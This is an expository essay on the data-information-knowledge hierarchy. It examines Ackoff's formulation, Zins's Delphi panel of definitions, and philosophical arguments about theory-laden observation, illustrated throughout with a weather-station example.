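# Data, information and knowledge: whether they form a real order, and what follows for machine understanding

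## What does the hierarchy of data, information and knowledge claim?

Textbooks in information science and management use the data-information-knowledge hierarchy to explain how people and organisations come to know things. Data lie at the bottom, information comes from data, and knowledge comes from information. Many versions put wisdom on top, so the model is usually called the DIKW hierarchy. It is also called the knowledge pyramid because teachers tend to draw it as a triangle. Rowley (2007), in *The wisdom hierarchy*, compared widely read textbooks and found that her field takes the model for granted. Williams (2014), in *Models, Metaphors and Symbols for Information and Knowledge Systems*, found more than seventy versions of the pyramid in a Google Images search in December 2013.

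Suppose an automatic weather station records the highest air temperature of each day. At the end of July its log holds thirty-one numbers. In the hierarchy's terms, these are data. The caretaker of a nearby office building calculates the average high for the month, and her answer, say 27 degrees Celsius, is information. She uses it to set the thermostat of the building's cooling system for the next summer, and her knowing how to do that is knowledge.

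### Ackoff's definitions

This use of the three words follows Russell Ackoff, a management consultant and former Wharton School professor, whose formulation later writers cite most often. Ackoff defines data as "symbols that represent properties of objects, events and their environments", which are produced by observation. Information answers questions such as who, what, when and how many, and people or computers infer it from data. The inference may be simple arithmetic, since the caretaker's 27 can be calculated from the log even if that number doesn't appear in it. Knowledge "is know-how, for example, how a system works", and it allows someone to turn information into instructions.

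For Ackoff, the purpose of the hierarchy was control, meaning making a system work efficiently, so a thermostat comes close to his ideal case. Bernstein, in *The Data-Information-Knowledge-Wisdom Hierarchy and its Antithesis*, notes that the hierarchy's perspective is managerial rather than scholarly, and that Ackoff does not account for inquiry or discovery. The scheme therefore suits a caretaker who has to cool a building better than a meteorologist who wants to know why the summer was hot.

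Ackoff also remarked that data and information differ in function, not structure. The number 27 on a slip of paper becomes information when it answers somebody's question, and until then, on Ackoff's view, it has no value. The US Census Bureau's *Designed Data and Organic Data* (2011) likewise holds that users turn data into information by bringing a question to the data. It illustrates this with the old joke about a thousand monkeys who eventually type out Shakespeare. The monkeys produce data with every keystroke, but only a reader can pick out the Shakespeare.

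### From Eliot to Ackoff

Many writers trace the hierarchy to T. S. Eliot's pageant play *The Rock* (1934), in which a chorus asks "Where is the wisdom we have lost in knowledge?" and then asks the same about knowledge lost in information. The lines name three of the four levels, leaving out data, and they describe a loss, whereas the textbooks describe a gain. Eduardo (2026), in *From Data to Wisdom*, points out that Eliot was not offering a formal taxonomy, and does not claim that Ackoff took his categories from the poem.

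Versions closer to the modern hierarchy came from economists and scholars of government. In 1955 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a series of signals, messages, information and knowledge. By 1970 such ideas were being applied to computers. Wallace (2007), in *Knowledge Management*, quotes McGeorge Bundy's keynote to a panel of the US House of Representatives, in which Bundy hoped that modern information systems would "convert data into knowledge" for social benefit. Nicholas Henry, writing on public administration in 1974, was among the first to use the phrase "knowledge management", meaning public policy for producing, spreading and using information. Henry defined data as raw facts. According to Williams, he then defined both information and knowledge as "data that changes us", which would leave two levels instead of the three in textbooks.

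Milan Zeleny, a professor of management systems at Fordham University, described all four levels in 1987, using the example of baking bread. Data correspond to the elements, information to the ingredients, knowledge to the choice of a recipe, and wisdom to the choice of a menu. Writers on the hierarchy regularly name him as a founder, but he rejected the idea most people take from the diagram, that enough processing turns the lower levels into the higher ones. In the abstract of his paper, Zeleny (1987) calls knowledge "a coordination of action" and denies that it is the processing of information. He adds that knowledge cannot be the purpose or the base of a symbol-computing management support system, the kind he associates with Herbert Simon.

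Ackoff gave his version in 1988, as a presidential address to the International Society for General Systems Research, and published it the next year as "From Data to Wisdom". Bernstein credits him as the first to put all the terms into one formula, although Zeleny's paper makes this doubtful. Unlike the textbook model, Ackoff's has a fifth level, understanding, between knowledge and wisdom. Bernstein summarizes understanding as the ability to assess and correct errors, while a popular web summary, *Data, Information, Knowledge, and Wisdom*, describes it as "appreciation of why". Most later versions drop this level, so they put a caretaker who can set the thermostat at the same level as one who can also explain why the setting failed last August.

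Ackoff also did not draw the hierarchy as a pyramid. He described it in prose, and others supplied the diagram. Williams found no verifiable pyramid diagram earlier than 2004, but the engineer Robert Lucky presented a four-tier pyramid in his 1989 book *Silicon Dreams*. Ackoff did give proportions that suit a pyramid well. By his estimate, data make up about 40 percent of what an average person's mind holds, information 30 percent, knowledge 20 percent and understanding 10 percent, with "virtually no wisdom". He offered no evidence for these figures, and it is hard to see what evidence could support them.

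This report leaves wisdom out from here on. For Ackoff, wisdom requires judgement about the value of acts, which always depends on the person who acts. He drew a conclusion about automata from this, which belongs with the question of machine understanding. Refining a temperature log further, however skilfully, does not tell anyone which ends to choose. Williams, reporting Rowley's survey, notes that the literature contains very little discussion of wisdom, and he suggests leaving it out of models of organisations for the time being. The disputes that can draw on definitions, proofs and experiments concern data, information and knowledge.

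### Five claims in one picture

The hierarchy makes several claims at once. Its defenders seldom separate them, and its critics often refute one and conclude that the whole model fails. The division below separates the claims so that readers can tell which of them a given piece of evidence affects. It does not come from Ackoff or any other author named here.

- Distinctness: data, information and knowledge are three different things.
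- Inclusion: each higher category contains the lower ones.
- Dependence: the higher category cannot exist without the lower.
- Sequence: the lower category comes first, and the higher is produced from it.
- Rank: the higher category is worth more.

Each claim has a basis in the literature. Ackoff wrote of his categories that "each of these includes the categories that fall below it". Tuomi (1999), in *Data Is More Than Knowledge*, describes the generally accepted view that data become information when people combine them into meaningful structures (sequence) and that data are a prerequisite for information (dependence). Tuomi then argues for the reverse order.

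The weather station example raises a problem for distinctness. A climatologist studying the last thirty summers enters the caretaker's 27 as one figure in a column of thirty. The number that was information in the office building is a datum in the climate study, and both uses are correct. Zeleny made the same point: "Data for some are information for others". Distinctness can still hold if it concerns roles, just as buyer and seller are different roles that one person can fill in the same afternoon. Ackoff's remark about function commits him to this version of the claim. It is weaker than the pyramid suggests, because the pyramid's layers look like different materials.

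One level can depend on another without including it, as an average shows. In a July when every daily high is 27 degrees, the thirty-one highs add up to 837 and average 27. The same is true of a July with fifteen days at 20 degrees, fifteen at 34 and one at 27, so nobody who has only the average can tell which July it was. The caretaker needed the daily readings to work out her average, so it depends on them, but it does not include them. Averaging discards detail, as does most processing that people do to answer a question.

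Ackoff's own percentages make literal inclusion even harder to believe. He says the mind is about forty percent data, thirty percent information, twenty percent knowledge and ten percent understanding. These add up to a hundred, which suggests that the categories don't overlap. If knowledge contained information and information contained data, knowledge would take up at least as much of the mind as data, not half as much. The percentages and literal containment therefore can't both be right. Read charitably, Ackoff meant something like "presupposes" by "includes", which makes his inclusion claim the same as the dependence claim.

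Information can also depend on data without being produced from it in a later step. If someone asks what the high was on 14 July, the caretaker reads out the entry, 30 degrees. She couldn't have answered without the entry, so the information depends on the datum. But she hasn't produced anything from it, because the entry itself is the answer. The question may even have come first, if the town put up the weather station because people kept asking.

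A caretaker who learned to set a building's cooling from a station's July averages followed the order of the hierarchy, from readings to an average to a skill. Her predecessor learned the same job from tenants' complaints and never looked at the station's log. The hierarchy therefore describes how one of them acquired the skill, but the skill does not depend on that route. A defender may answer that the complaints were data too. Perhaps they were, but then "data" no longer means recorded observations of the kind Ackoff described, and the claim that data come first becomes much harder to test.

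Scholars have accepted some of the hierarchy's claims while rejecting others. Eduardo keeps Ackoff's five categories as distinct functions (observing, interpreting, modelling, appraising and judging) but denies that they form a sequence. A scientist may start from a surprising observation and a policymaker from a decision that has to be made, and each then moves back and forth between the functions. On this reading, the pyramid's narrowing shape shows only that sound judgement is scarcer than raw observation.

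Rank differs from the other four because it concerns value. Ackoff plainly believed that each level is worth more than the one below it. *Dr. Russell Ackoff*, an article for architects, reports an aphorism from a 1994 talk to educators, by which an ounce of anything from information up to wisdom is worth a pound of what lies one level below it. At sixteen ounces to the pound, the four steps make an ounce of wisdom worth 4,096 pounds of data.

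This seems right for the caretaker in an ordinary summer, when one average serves her better than a page of readings, but not once her purpose changes. If July's temperatures swung between 20 and 34 degrees, a cooling plan made for 27 would suit almost no day of the month, and she would do better with the readings. A technician who sees thirty-one identical entries will suspect a stuck sensor, which the average would hide. Williams makes a related complaint that Ackoff's view, that information ages quickly while knowledge lasts, is at odds with the value people now see in old records and long series of measurements. In these cases, value depends on what somebody wants to do, and height in the pyramid is a poor guide to it.

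Some of these claims imply others. Inclusion, taken literally, implies dependence, because if information is part of knowledge, there is no knowledge without information. Dependence does not imply inclusion, as the two Julys show. Sequence implies at least a weak form of distinctness, because producing one thing from another requires two things, or one thing in two roles. None of the other claims implies rank.

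### Representation, propositions and two kinds of knowing

The arguments about these claims draw on a few ideas from philosophy, the most basic of which is representation. A representation is a state or mark that stands for something else and can do so correctly or incorrectly. The entry "30" for 14 July stands for the air temperature that day. If sunlight heated a badly shaded sensor and the air reached only 26 degrees, the entry is wrong. A puddle beside the station also shrinks in the heat, but nobody would call the puddle mistaken. The possibility of error separates representing a thing from merely being affected by it. Ackoff defines data as symbols that represent properties, so on his definition representation is present from the bottom level up.

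A proposition is what a statement claims to be the case, and it is true or false. "The high on 14 July was 30 degrees Celsius" and "The high on 14 July was 86 degrees Fahrenheit" are different sentences that express the same proposition. The mark "30" expresses a proposition only when combined with a date, a place, a unit and the convention that the column lists daily highs. Writers about the hierarchy disagree about whether a datum is the mark alone or the mark together with all of this. The disagreement matters because someone who includes the conventions has already put meaning into the data.

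Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. Know-that is knowledge of propositions, such as the caretaker's knowledge that the July average was 27. Know-how is ability, such as her ability to set the cooling. Some know-how is easy to put into rules, such as "if the average is above 25, start the cooling at seven". Other know-how is harder to put into rules, such as riding a bicycle, since few riders can say which facts the skill consists of. Some philosophers hold that even this know-how consists of knowing facts, many of them unspoken, while others deny it. The distinction matters for the hierarchy because Ackoff's lower levels consist of things that one can write down as propositions, while his knowledge is know-how. Further processing is therefore not enough to reach knowledge, because knowledge is a different kind of thing from the levels below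 it.

When philosophers speak of knowledge without qualification, they usually mean know-that, which the standard account, going back to Plato, defines as justified true belief. The caretaker knows that the July average was 27 if it was 27, she believes it was, and she has good reason to believe it, for instance because she worked it out from a reliable log. If the sensor was faulty and the true figure was 24, she has a justified belief but no knowledge. If she guessed 27 and happened to be right, her belief is true but unjustified, so she still does not know. In the public version of this account, a community knows something if it is true and the community accepts it and has evidence for it.

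On the philosophers' account, the caretaker has knowledge as soon as she has worked out the average and trusts it for good reason, even before she touches the thermostat. On Ackoff's account, she has only information then. Her predecessor, who kept the building comfortable for years but could not have stated the July average, had knowledge in Ackoff's sense but did not know the average in the philosophers' sense.

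## Do the people who use the three words agree on what they mean?

Ackoff and the philosophers may disagree about what counts as knowledge only because they belong to traditions whose members seldom read each other. Information science, which grew out of librarianship and studies how people store, organise and find information, has more reason to settle the matter. Between 2003 and 2005, Chaim Zins, an Israeli information scientist, asked leading scholars in the field to define the three terms. *Conceptual approaches for defining data, information, and knowledge* (Zins, 2007) reports on a panel of 57 scholars from 16 countries, 45 of whom supplied 130 definitions.

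### The Delphi panel

In a Delphi study, an organiser sends a panel of experts several rounds of questions, basing each round on the answers to the last. Zins ran one in three rounds by email, hoping either to reach consensus or to sharpen the disagreements. Capurro and Zins's *Knowledge Map of Information Science* reproduces the first questionnaire with the answers of Rafael Capurro, a philosopher on the panel. The questionnaire asked panellists to define each term, then to say whether the three form a sequential order, and then to comment on Zins's own definitions.

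When Zins asked the panellists about the order of the three terms, he argued that if information is the raw material of knowledge, information science should study data and information but not knowledge. Yet the field, he noted, has branches called knowledge organization and knowledge management. This gave the panellists a reason to doubt the sequence before they answered. Their definitions, which the questionnaire asked for earlier, are better evidence.

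The study's website, also titled *Knowledge Map of Information Science*, lists the definitions by contributor. Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic of Mälardalen University in Sweden gave the textbook answer: information is "the end product of data processing" and knowledge "the end product of information processing". Richard Smiraglia of Long Island University swapped the top two levels. He defined knowledge as processed data that becomes information when somebody perceives it, so knowledge is "more than data, but not yet information". Yves François Le Coadic, from France, reversed the whole order. He wrote that knowledge is an idea that forms in the mind, information is recorded knowledge, and a datum is a coded representation of information, for example in ASCII characters. Capurro called the hierarchy "a fairytale" because, he argued, no observation is purely given.

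About half of the 45 panellists define information as data with something added, but they add different things. Henri Dou defines it as the sum of the data about an entity, so the weather station's complete log for July qualifies as it stands. Charles Davis requires that the data reach somebody and prove valuable in a decision, so the log becomes information only when the caretaker uses it to reset the thermostat. Maria Pinto requires a sender who arranges data with the goal of changing what the receiver knows. An automatic station has no goals, so by her definition its log is not information, however many people read it, unless the engineers who built the station count as senders.

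Opinions probably differ more than Zins's panel suggests. Michael Buckland of the University of California, Berkeley, sat on the panel and was surprised at how much agreement Zins found. In Zins, Debons and colleagues' *Knowledge Map of Information Science* (2007), a collection of reflections by eleven participants, Buckland attributes part of that agreement to the choice of panellists. He thought people who attend the conferences on the foundations of information science would have disagreed more.

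### In a mind or on a shelf

Zins sorted the definitions by whether each author locates data, information and knowledge in a person's mind or in public signs that anybody could perceive, such as printed words or digital records. He calls the mental domain "subjective", meaning only that it belongs to a person, and the public one "universal". He found five combinations.

| Public signs | In a person's mind |
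|---|---|
| data, information | knowledge |
| data | information, knowledge |
| data, information, knowledge | information, knowledge |
| data, information | data, information, knowledge |
| data, information, knowledge | data, information, knowledge |

The combination at the top is the most common. On that view, a spreadsheet can turn data into information by calculating an average, and a person is needed only to turn information into knowledge. For an author who treats only data as public, a person is already needed to turn data into information, because a figure that nobody has understood is not yet information. Two people can therefore agree that processing turns data into information while one uses "processing" to mean arithmetic and the other uses it to mean understanding.

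Where an author places data, information and knowledge also affects whether one can contain another. If data are marks in a logbook and knowledge is a thought in the caretaker's head, her knowledge cannot literally contain the data. Knowledge can literally contain information and data only for authors who put all three in the same place, whether in the mind, in public or in both.

Zins himself does not accept the textbook order. He gives the example of hearing a noise outside and recognising it as a running car engine. He prefers to count both the noise and its meaning as data, rather than calling the meaning information, and to reserve "information" for empirical knowledge, such as his knowing that the engine is on and the car is leaving. Information is then "a type of knowledge, rather than an intermediate stage". Knowing that every triangle has three sides isn't empirical, so on Zins's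 definitions somebody can have knowledge without information. This counts against the claim that knowledge depends on information only if one accepts his narrow use of "information", which excludes the sentence about triangles.

### Information as a thing

More than a decade earlier, *Information as Thing* (Buckland, 1991) had separated what is in a person's mind from what is public by distinguishing three uses of the word "information". Information-as-process is the act of informing, which changes what somebody knows. Information-as-knowledge is what the person learns. Information-as-thing is any object that people regard as informative, such as a book or a database. When the caretaker reads the station's log, the log is the thing, her reading of it is the process, and what she now believes about July is the knowledge.

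Librarians need the third use because a library can buy, catalogue, shelve and lend a book, but not what a reader learns from it. Buckland extends the point to every information system, including expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored rules. On his definitions no such system is "knowledge-based", since it works only on physical representations of knowledge, and a representation "is no more knowledge than the film is the event". He concedes that this distinction may be too sharp, because brains may also store knowledge in some physical form, but he keeps it for the time being because he finds it useful.

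Some theorists rejected this use of the word. The economist Fritz Machlup held that "information" properly means the telling of something or what somebody tells, and that other uses are metaphors or mistakes. Buckland replied that language is as people use it. This shows that the word has this sense, but not that the sense is helpful. His observation about what libraries store and retrieve is a stronger argument for this use.

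Buckland's scheme doesn't fit the pyramid. He treats data as one kind of information-as-thing, alongside texts, objects and events. He describes data as things that somebody has processed for use, whereas textbooks usually describe data as unprocessed. Urs (2025), in *Reframing Information*, recounts how Buckland opened a museum drawer of preserved woodpeckers, wondered why a university would give scarce space to dead birds, and came to see them as "documents with feathers". The birds are information because researchers learn from them, so information-as-thing is a role an object can take on.

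In his reflections on the Delphi study he called bits, texts and beliefs "different in kind, not a single ingredient cooked to varying degrees". On this view the three are strongly distinct but don't form a sequence, at least if that means refining one material in stages. The log doesn't turn into the caretaker's belief, since it stays in the file after she has read it.

### Textbooks, newspapers and data managers

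Rowley chose textbooks for her 2007 review partly because she expected them to define the terms more consistently than collections of articles would. She found that they typically define information in terms of data and knowledge in terms of information, but agree much less about the process that turns one into the next. Depending on the definition, data become information when they take on a meaningful and useful form, when they form an aggregate that makes decisions easier, or when they add to the understanding of a subject. A colour chart of the July highs, for example, gives data a meaningful and useful form without aggregating anything. The textbooks therefore share the assumption that each concept depends on the one before it, but they mostly agree only that some process leads from one to the next, not on what that process is.

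Baškarada and Koronios (2013), in *Data, Information, Knowledge, Wisdom (DIKW)*, examined how journalists and practitioners use the words. They searched Google News for "data", "information", "knowledge" and "wisdom" and read the top five articles for each. "Data" and "information" seemed interchangeable in most contexts. For instance, a notice that offered the "latest traffic information" could have offered traffic data. "Knowledge" was always attributed to somebody, such as a student or an ice hockey fan. Five articles per word is a very small sample, but the result fits the most common of Zins's combinations, which treats data and information as public and knowledge as something in the mind.

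Baškarada and Koronios also ran an online discussion among sixteen information systems specialists, who tried to distinguish data from information but reached no significant consensus. One compared data to a raw diamond that becomes information after polishing. Another had concluded that information is high-quality data, which would make the difference a matter of degree. A data governance architect held that data alone are not meaningful, and gave the example "The car I see is red." Baškarada and Koronios question whether such an observation lacks meaning, and they are right to, because the sentence makes a claim that is true or false.

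One proposal defines data as physical signs, information as the meaning that arises when a mind processes data, and knowledge as a person's beliefs that others have judged to be true. People also take in fiction and propaganda, so under these definitions a person's knowledge is a subset of her information. Ackoff held the opposite view, that knowledge includes information.

Ribeiro and dos Santos (2020), in *Isso não é uma pirâmide* ("This is not a pyramid"), reviewed 32 years of articles on the hierarchy for the Brazilian journal *Ciência da Informação*. They found that the model had become popular, but that researchers had done very little to interpret it critically or to check empirically how its elements connect. They doubt that a pyramid is the best picture of how knowledge comes about and call for empirical studies. The model's popularity is poor evidence for the sequence, since most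 authors who repeat it have not checked it.

### Substituting the definitions

Buckland told Urs that the literature he was reacting to in 1991 was "muddled and circular", with people defining information in terms of itself. Substitution is a simple test for this: put each definition in place of the word it defines, and see what is left. A 2005 textbook by Chaffey and Wood, one of those that Baškarada and Koronios quote, supplies a complete chain:

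- Data are separate, objective facts or observations that nobody has organised or processed and that carry no specific meaning.
- Information is "data which adds value to the understanding of a subject".
- Knowledge is data and information together with expert opinion, skills and experience, which make it a valuable aid to decisions.

After the first substitution, information consists of unorganised facts that carry no specific meaning and add value to the understanding of a subject. It is hard to see how facts without meaning could add to understanding, and nothing in the definition gives them meaning.

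The second substitution removes a level, because information here is a kind of data. "Data and information" then just means data, as "animals and dogs" just means animals. Knowledge becomes data plus expert opinion, skills and experience. But an expert is somebody who knows a subject well, and a skill is know-how, which is what Ackoff meant by knowledge, so knowledge is being defined as data plus knowledge.

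Circular definitions like this are a problem for the hierarchy because its defenders use the chain to explain where knowledge comes from. They are harmless in a dictionary, where a reader who already understands one word can work out the others. Chaffey and Wood's definitions describe how someone with expertise gains more of it by looking at data, but not how anyone gets expertise in the first place. Haidar Moukdad, a member of Zins's panel, stated the same circle openly when he defined knowledge as a reservoir of information in the mind and added that people need knowledge to turn data into information. Taken strictly, this means nobody could acquire a first piece of knowledge or information.

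Some chains of definitions avoid the circle. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *The DIKW Pyramid and the Process of Conducting an Advanced Review*, a library post from December 2024, defines data as observed factual elements, information as organized data and knowledge as processed information. Substituting each definition into the next makes knowledge "processed, organized, observed factual elements", which doesn't refer back to knowledge. But this definition is too broad. If a spreadsheet sorts the thirty-one July highs and converts them to Fahrenheit, the resulting column counts as knowledge even if nobody has looked at it. The column wouldn't qualify even in Zins's public sense of the word, which requires the signs to represent something that a person justifiably believes. The post offers these only as working definitions, and its author doubts that some levels are worth more than others,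 since value depends on what the reader is looking for.

### When a change of labels is enough

A distinction can be real even if people use the words for it loosely. Shoppers use "weight" and "mass" interchangeably, but physicists measure them as two different quantities. Some of the disagreements on Zins's panel may be only about words. Smiraglia and Dodig-Crnkovic both begin with raw data that somebody then processes. If his "knowledge" is roughly her "information", and his "information" is roughly her "knowledge", they describe much the same stages with the two labels swapped.

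Dodig-Crnkovic and Le Coadic disagree about more than labels. Her process begins with observations and ends with an organised understanding of them, while his begins with an idea in somebody's mind and ends in computer code. Both processes happen. The caretaker follows Dodig-Crnkovic's order when she works from the log to a cooling plan, and Le Coadic's when she writes the plan down and emails it to her successor, whose computer stores it as coded characters. Observations, records and beliefs are distinct in both cases, but the order is reversed. A defender of the hierarchy can still hold that the route from log to plan is the usual one, or the one that managers should care about. That is a claim about how people come to know things, and it needs evidence other than definitions.

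## Can there be data without prior knowledge?

The route from a weather log to a cooling plan can start with the log only if the log itself requires no knowledge. Textbooks assume this when they call data raw or describe them as facts that nobody has interpreted yet. The word *data*, Latin for "things given", encourages the idea. Capurro objected on Zins's panel that no observation is purely given, and most philosophers of science would agree. Feser (2025) notes that the view that theory-neutral observation is an illusion became commonplace in their field in the twentieth century.

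Leonelli (2015), in *What Counts as Scientific Data?*, describes a paradox: scientists value data as something given, yet they plainly make the data themselves. A researcher's notes and photographs of wild bison depend on her camera, where she stood and what interested her. The weather station's log similarly depends on engineers who decided that daily highs were worth recording, chose a spot for the sensor and settled when a day begins.

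### The needle and the voltage

A defender of raw data can admit all this, because choosing what to measure does not settle what the result will be. A more serious objection is that prior knowledge also shapes the content of the result. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson called seeing a "theory-laden" undertaking and wrote that "Observation of x is shaped by prior knowledge of x." Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, took up the idea in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In one of his examples, Aristotle and Galileo both look at a swinging stone, but Aristotle sees a stone being held back from falling and Galileo sees a pendulum.

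*Disambiguating the theory dependence of observation thesis (TDOT)*, a post on the philosophy blog Evolving Thoughts, rightly calls Hanson's formulation vague. It could mean that the two men had different visual experiences, which is a question for psychologists, or only that they described the same sight in words that presuppose different theories. This second, weaker reading is enough to challenge the idea of raw data.

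In his article on the pyramid for the encyclopedia of ISKO, the International Society for Knowledge Organization, the information scientist Martin Frické shows how data can depend on theory. His example of a datum is "the voltage in the circuit is 2 volts", which he contrasts with "the needle on the voltmeter points to 2". Inferring the voltage from the needle requires theory. In an old-fashioned meter, the circuit drives a small current through a coil between magnets, and the coil turns against a spring, so a larger current moves the needle further. By Ohm's law, voltage is current times resistance. If the meter has a resistance of 20,000 ohms and a current of 0.0001 amperes flows through it, the voltage is 2 volts, and the maker has printed a 2 where the needle then stops. Somebody who knows none of this, and has no expert to rely on, can report the needle's position but has no reason to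 say anything about the circuit. She also wouldn't realise that if a colleague had turned the range switch to "×10", the needle at 2 would mean 20 volts.

Treating the needle's position, rather than the voltage, as the raw datum does little to support the textbook account. Ackoff defines data as symbols that represent properties of objects, and without the theory, the needle's position represents nothing about the circuit. Even reporting the position takes some knowledge, such as which end of the needle to read, though far less than reporting the voltage.

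The person who takes a reading does not need to know the theory behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* makes this point about thermometers. Using a thermometer reading as evidence relies on theoretical claims, and if those claims were false, the evidence would be undermined even if the user had never heard of them. The caretaker can therefore copy "30" from the log without knowing how the sensor works, but her datum still depends on the engineers' prior knowledge.

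### Tuomi's reversed hierarchy

Tuomi argues that people need knowledge before they can produce information, and information before they can produce data. The argument starts with a person who knows something, much of it unspoken. To pass it on, she has to put it into words, and this articulated knowledge is information. Readers still have to work out some of what she means, which people do easily and most databases cannot. So before anyone can store the information in a database, someone must decide which items to record, in what format, and how to interpret each one. People then cut the information to fit this fixed structure, and what remains is data.

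One of Tuomi's cases is a database with fields for person, city and country. Suppose an office manager knows that her colleague Maria has moved to Lyon for work but spends most weekends in Porto with her family. She can say this in one sentence, but the database holds only "Maria", "Lyon" and "France", and omits Porto because the designer allowed one city per person. The designer also knew, before entering any names, that people live in cities and that cities lie in countries. Without that structure, "Lyon" could be a birthplace, a destination or a surname. A program can count the staff in France without understanding what France is, but only because people did the interpreting beforehand. This helps explain Tuomi's title, *Data Is More Than Knowledge*, because making data takes additional work after somebody already knows something.

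The other case is a thermometer whose design relies on the gas law. The pressure of a gas in a rigid, sealed container is proportional to its absolute temperature, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.15. From 0 to 30 degrees Celsius, the pressure therefore rises by about 11 percent (303.15/273.15 ≈ 1.11). The maker writes "30" on the dial where the pressure is 11 percent above its value at 0 degrees. Reading "30" off the dial seems like picking up a simple fact because the maker has already applied the law.

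The history of thermometers does not quite fit Tuomi's order. People used the expansion of air to compare temperatures early in the seventeenth century, but physicists worked out the law relating a gas's volume to its temperature only around 1800. The early makers needed to know that air expands when it warms up, but not the gas law. Thermometer readings helped physicists find the law, and later makers used it to build better thermometers. Frické calls the relation between data and knowledge a two-way process, which describes this history better than either order does.

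Tuomi's order also describes how people make a database, while the textbook order describes how people use one. A new employee who looks Maria up starts with a row of entries and ends up knowing where Maria lives. Tuomi is right that this depends on prior knowledge, because the employee has to know what the columns mean. But she doesn't need to know Maria's address already, since she uses the database to find it.

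### Differences in a context

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, defines data without mentioning knowledge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, he calls a datum "a putative fact regarding some difference or lack of uniformity within some context". A black dot on a white sheet is a datum because of the contrast, so the white paper is as much a part of the datum as the dot. On black paper, the dot would not be noticeable. Floridi infers that "nothing seems to be a datum per se."

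He applies the definition at three levels, with Latin names:

- *De re* data are differences in the world itself, before anybody has interpreted them.
- *De signo* data are differences between physical states, or between perceptions of them, such as a higher and a lower charge in a battery.
- *De dicto* data are differences between symbols, such as the letters A and B.

At the weather station, the air differed in some way between 14 and 15 July, the sensor was in a different electrical state on each day, and the log has two different numerals. Here each difference makes the next one possible.

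The *de re* level is the best candidate for raw data, since the air differed whether or not anybody had put up a weather station. But Floridi says that people never encounter such differences uninterpreted, and only infer that they exist because experience requires some source. He adds that nobody can give an example of one. Even "the air was warmer on the 14th" describes the difference in somebody's terms. The hierarchy's bottom layer must be something people can process, so it can't consist of differences that nobody has registered.

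For the other two levels, the context often includes what somebody expects. Floridi counts absences as data and cites the story "Silver Blaze", in which Sherlock Holmes solves the case because a dog stayed silent. The silence was a datum for Holmes because he knew that a dog would normally bark at a stranger. Likewise, a missing entry for 19 July suggests a power cut to a technician who knows that the station reports daily, but is just a gap to a visitor who doesn't. Floridi's definition therefore omits the word "knowledge" only because "context" covers it.

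### Taking something as evidence

Leonelli explicitly defines data in terms of use. Any object counts as a datum if somebody treats it as potential evidence for a claim about the world and people can pass it around. It has to be portable because a scientific claim needs evidence that other researchers can inspect. A colony of genetically engineered mice that behave oddly can be data, and so can videos of the mice or samples of their blood. She concludes, "There is no such thing as data in and of themselves."

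Leonelli also denies that data have to represent anything in particular. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, defined data in 2012 as "numbers, characters or images that designate an attribute of a phenomenon", which is close to Ackoff's definition. Leonelli objects that biologists often run an instrument simply because they have one and hope the results will suggest questions later, so they don't know which phenomenon the output documents. She also points out that the same output can serve as evidence about several phenomena.

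The philosopher Karl Popper thought collecting of this kind was absurd. In his story, which Frické's article repeats, a man spends his life writing down everything he can observe and leaves the notes to the Royal Society as evidence. Popper argued that nobody can start from pure observations, without anything like a theory. Unlike this man, Leonelli's biologists rely on prior knowledge even when they have no specific hypothesis to test. Designing a DNA sequencer takes a great deal of chemistry, and the biologists who run one expect its output to be evidence of something.

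Leonelli's case against representation is weaker. The entry "30" may support claims about heatwaves, faulty sensors or electricity bills, but it still stands for the air temperature on 14 July, correctly or not. Leonelli holds that data are neither true nor false in themselves, while Frické holds that data must be true, so mistaken data are not data, just as counterfeit money is not money. Neither rule fits everything that scientists call data. They use both a numeral in a labelled column and a mouse as evidence, but only the numeral can be wrong.

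It also matters how much use her definition requires. If it is enough that somebody expects a reading to serve as evidence, the reading remains a datum when one researcher loses interest in it and another takes it up for a different purpose. So even if nothing is a datum until somebody sees it as possible evidence, a reading does not have to change whenever the question does.

### The melting point of lead

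A person can produce good data without understanding what the data will reveal. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, explain how by distinguishing data from phenomena, the general facts about the world for which data are evidence. To find the melting point of lead, an experimenter puts powdered lead in a thin tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, heats the tube and notes the reading when the lead changes colour. Each trial gives a slightly different number because the lead is not quite pure, there is a small gap between it and the sensor, and she cannot spot the exact moment of melting. These readings are the data, and the phenomenon is that lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius, although possibly none of her readings is exactly 327.

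An experimenter estimates the melting point of lead by taking the mean of her readings. This makes sense if many small errors act independently, are of roughly equal size, add together, and push the readings up as often as down. She therefore needs to know something about her equipment and about errors, but not why lead melts at 327 degrees. A theory of molecular structure might explain the melting point, but it could not explain why her fourth trial came out at, say, 326.8. In particle physics, laboratories have used relatively untrained staff and computer programs to pick out interesting photographs of particle tracks. Bogen and Woodward note that the staff and programs can do this without understanding the theory that explains the tracks, or even the physics of the equipment.

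Their account supports part of the textbook order. Researchers take readings, infer a phenomenon from them and look for a theory to explain it, though a logical gap may remain between a few samples and a general statement about lead. *Making contact with observations* disputes part of this account. It argues, with the melting point of lead as one example, that physicists can also derive the data from theory if they add suitable assumptions. Even if this is right, researchers can read the thermometer without the theory.

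In *Observations, Theories and the Evolution of the Human Spirit*, Bogen and Woodward also criticise standard discussions of theory-ladenness for assuming that observational evidence consists of sentences or propositions. Frické's voltmeter example relies on this assumption. The sentence "The voltage is 2 volts" uses a theoretical term, so it is easy to see how theory enters it. A photograph of particle tracks makes no statement, so theory has to enter through the design of the equipment and people's reasons for trusting the picture.

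### Unexpected readings and old records

Hanson says that prior knowledge of *x* shapes observation of *x*. If observers always had to know already what they were trying to find out, data could never correct anyone. But an observer who reports "2 volts" relies mostly on knowledge of voltmeters to find out the voltage of a particular circuit. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, suggests that all scientific observation may depend on background theories, but not necessarily on the theory under test, and that this independence can keep a test from being circular. Feser argues that Hanson's own treatment shows that theory-ladenness does not by itself lead to relativism.

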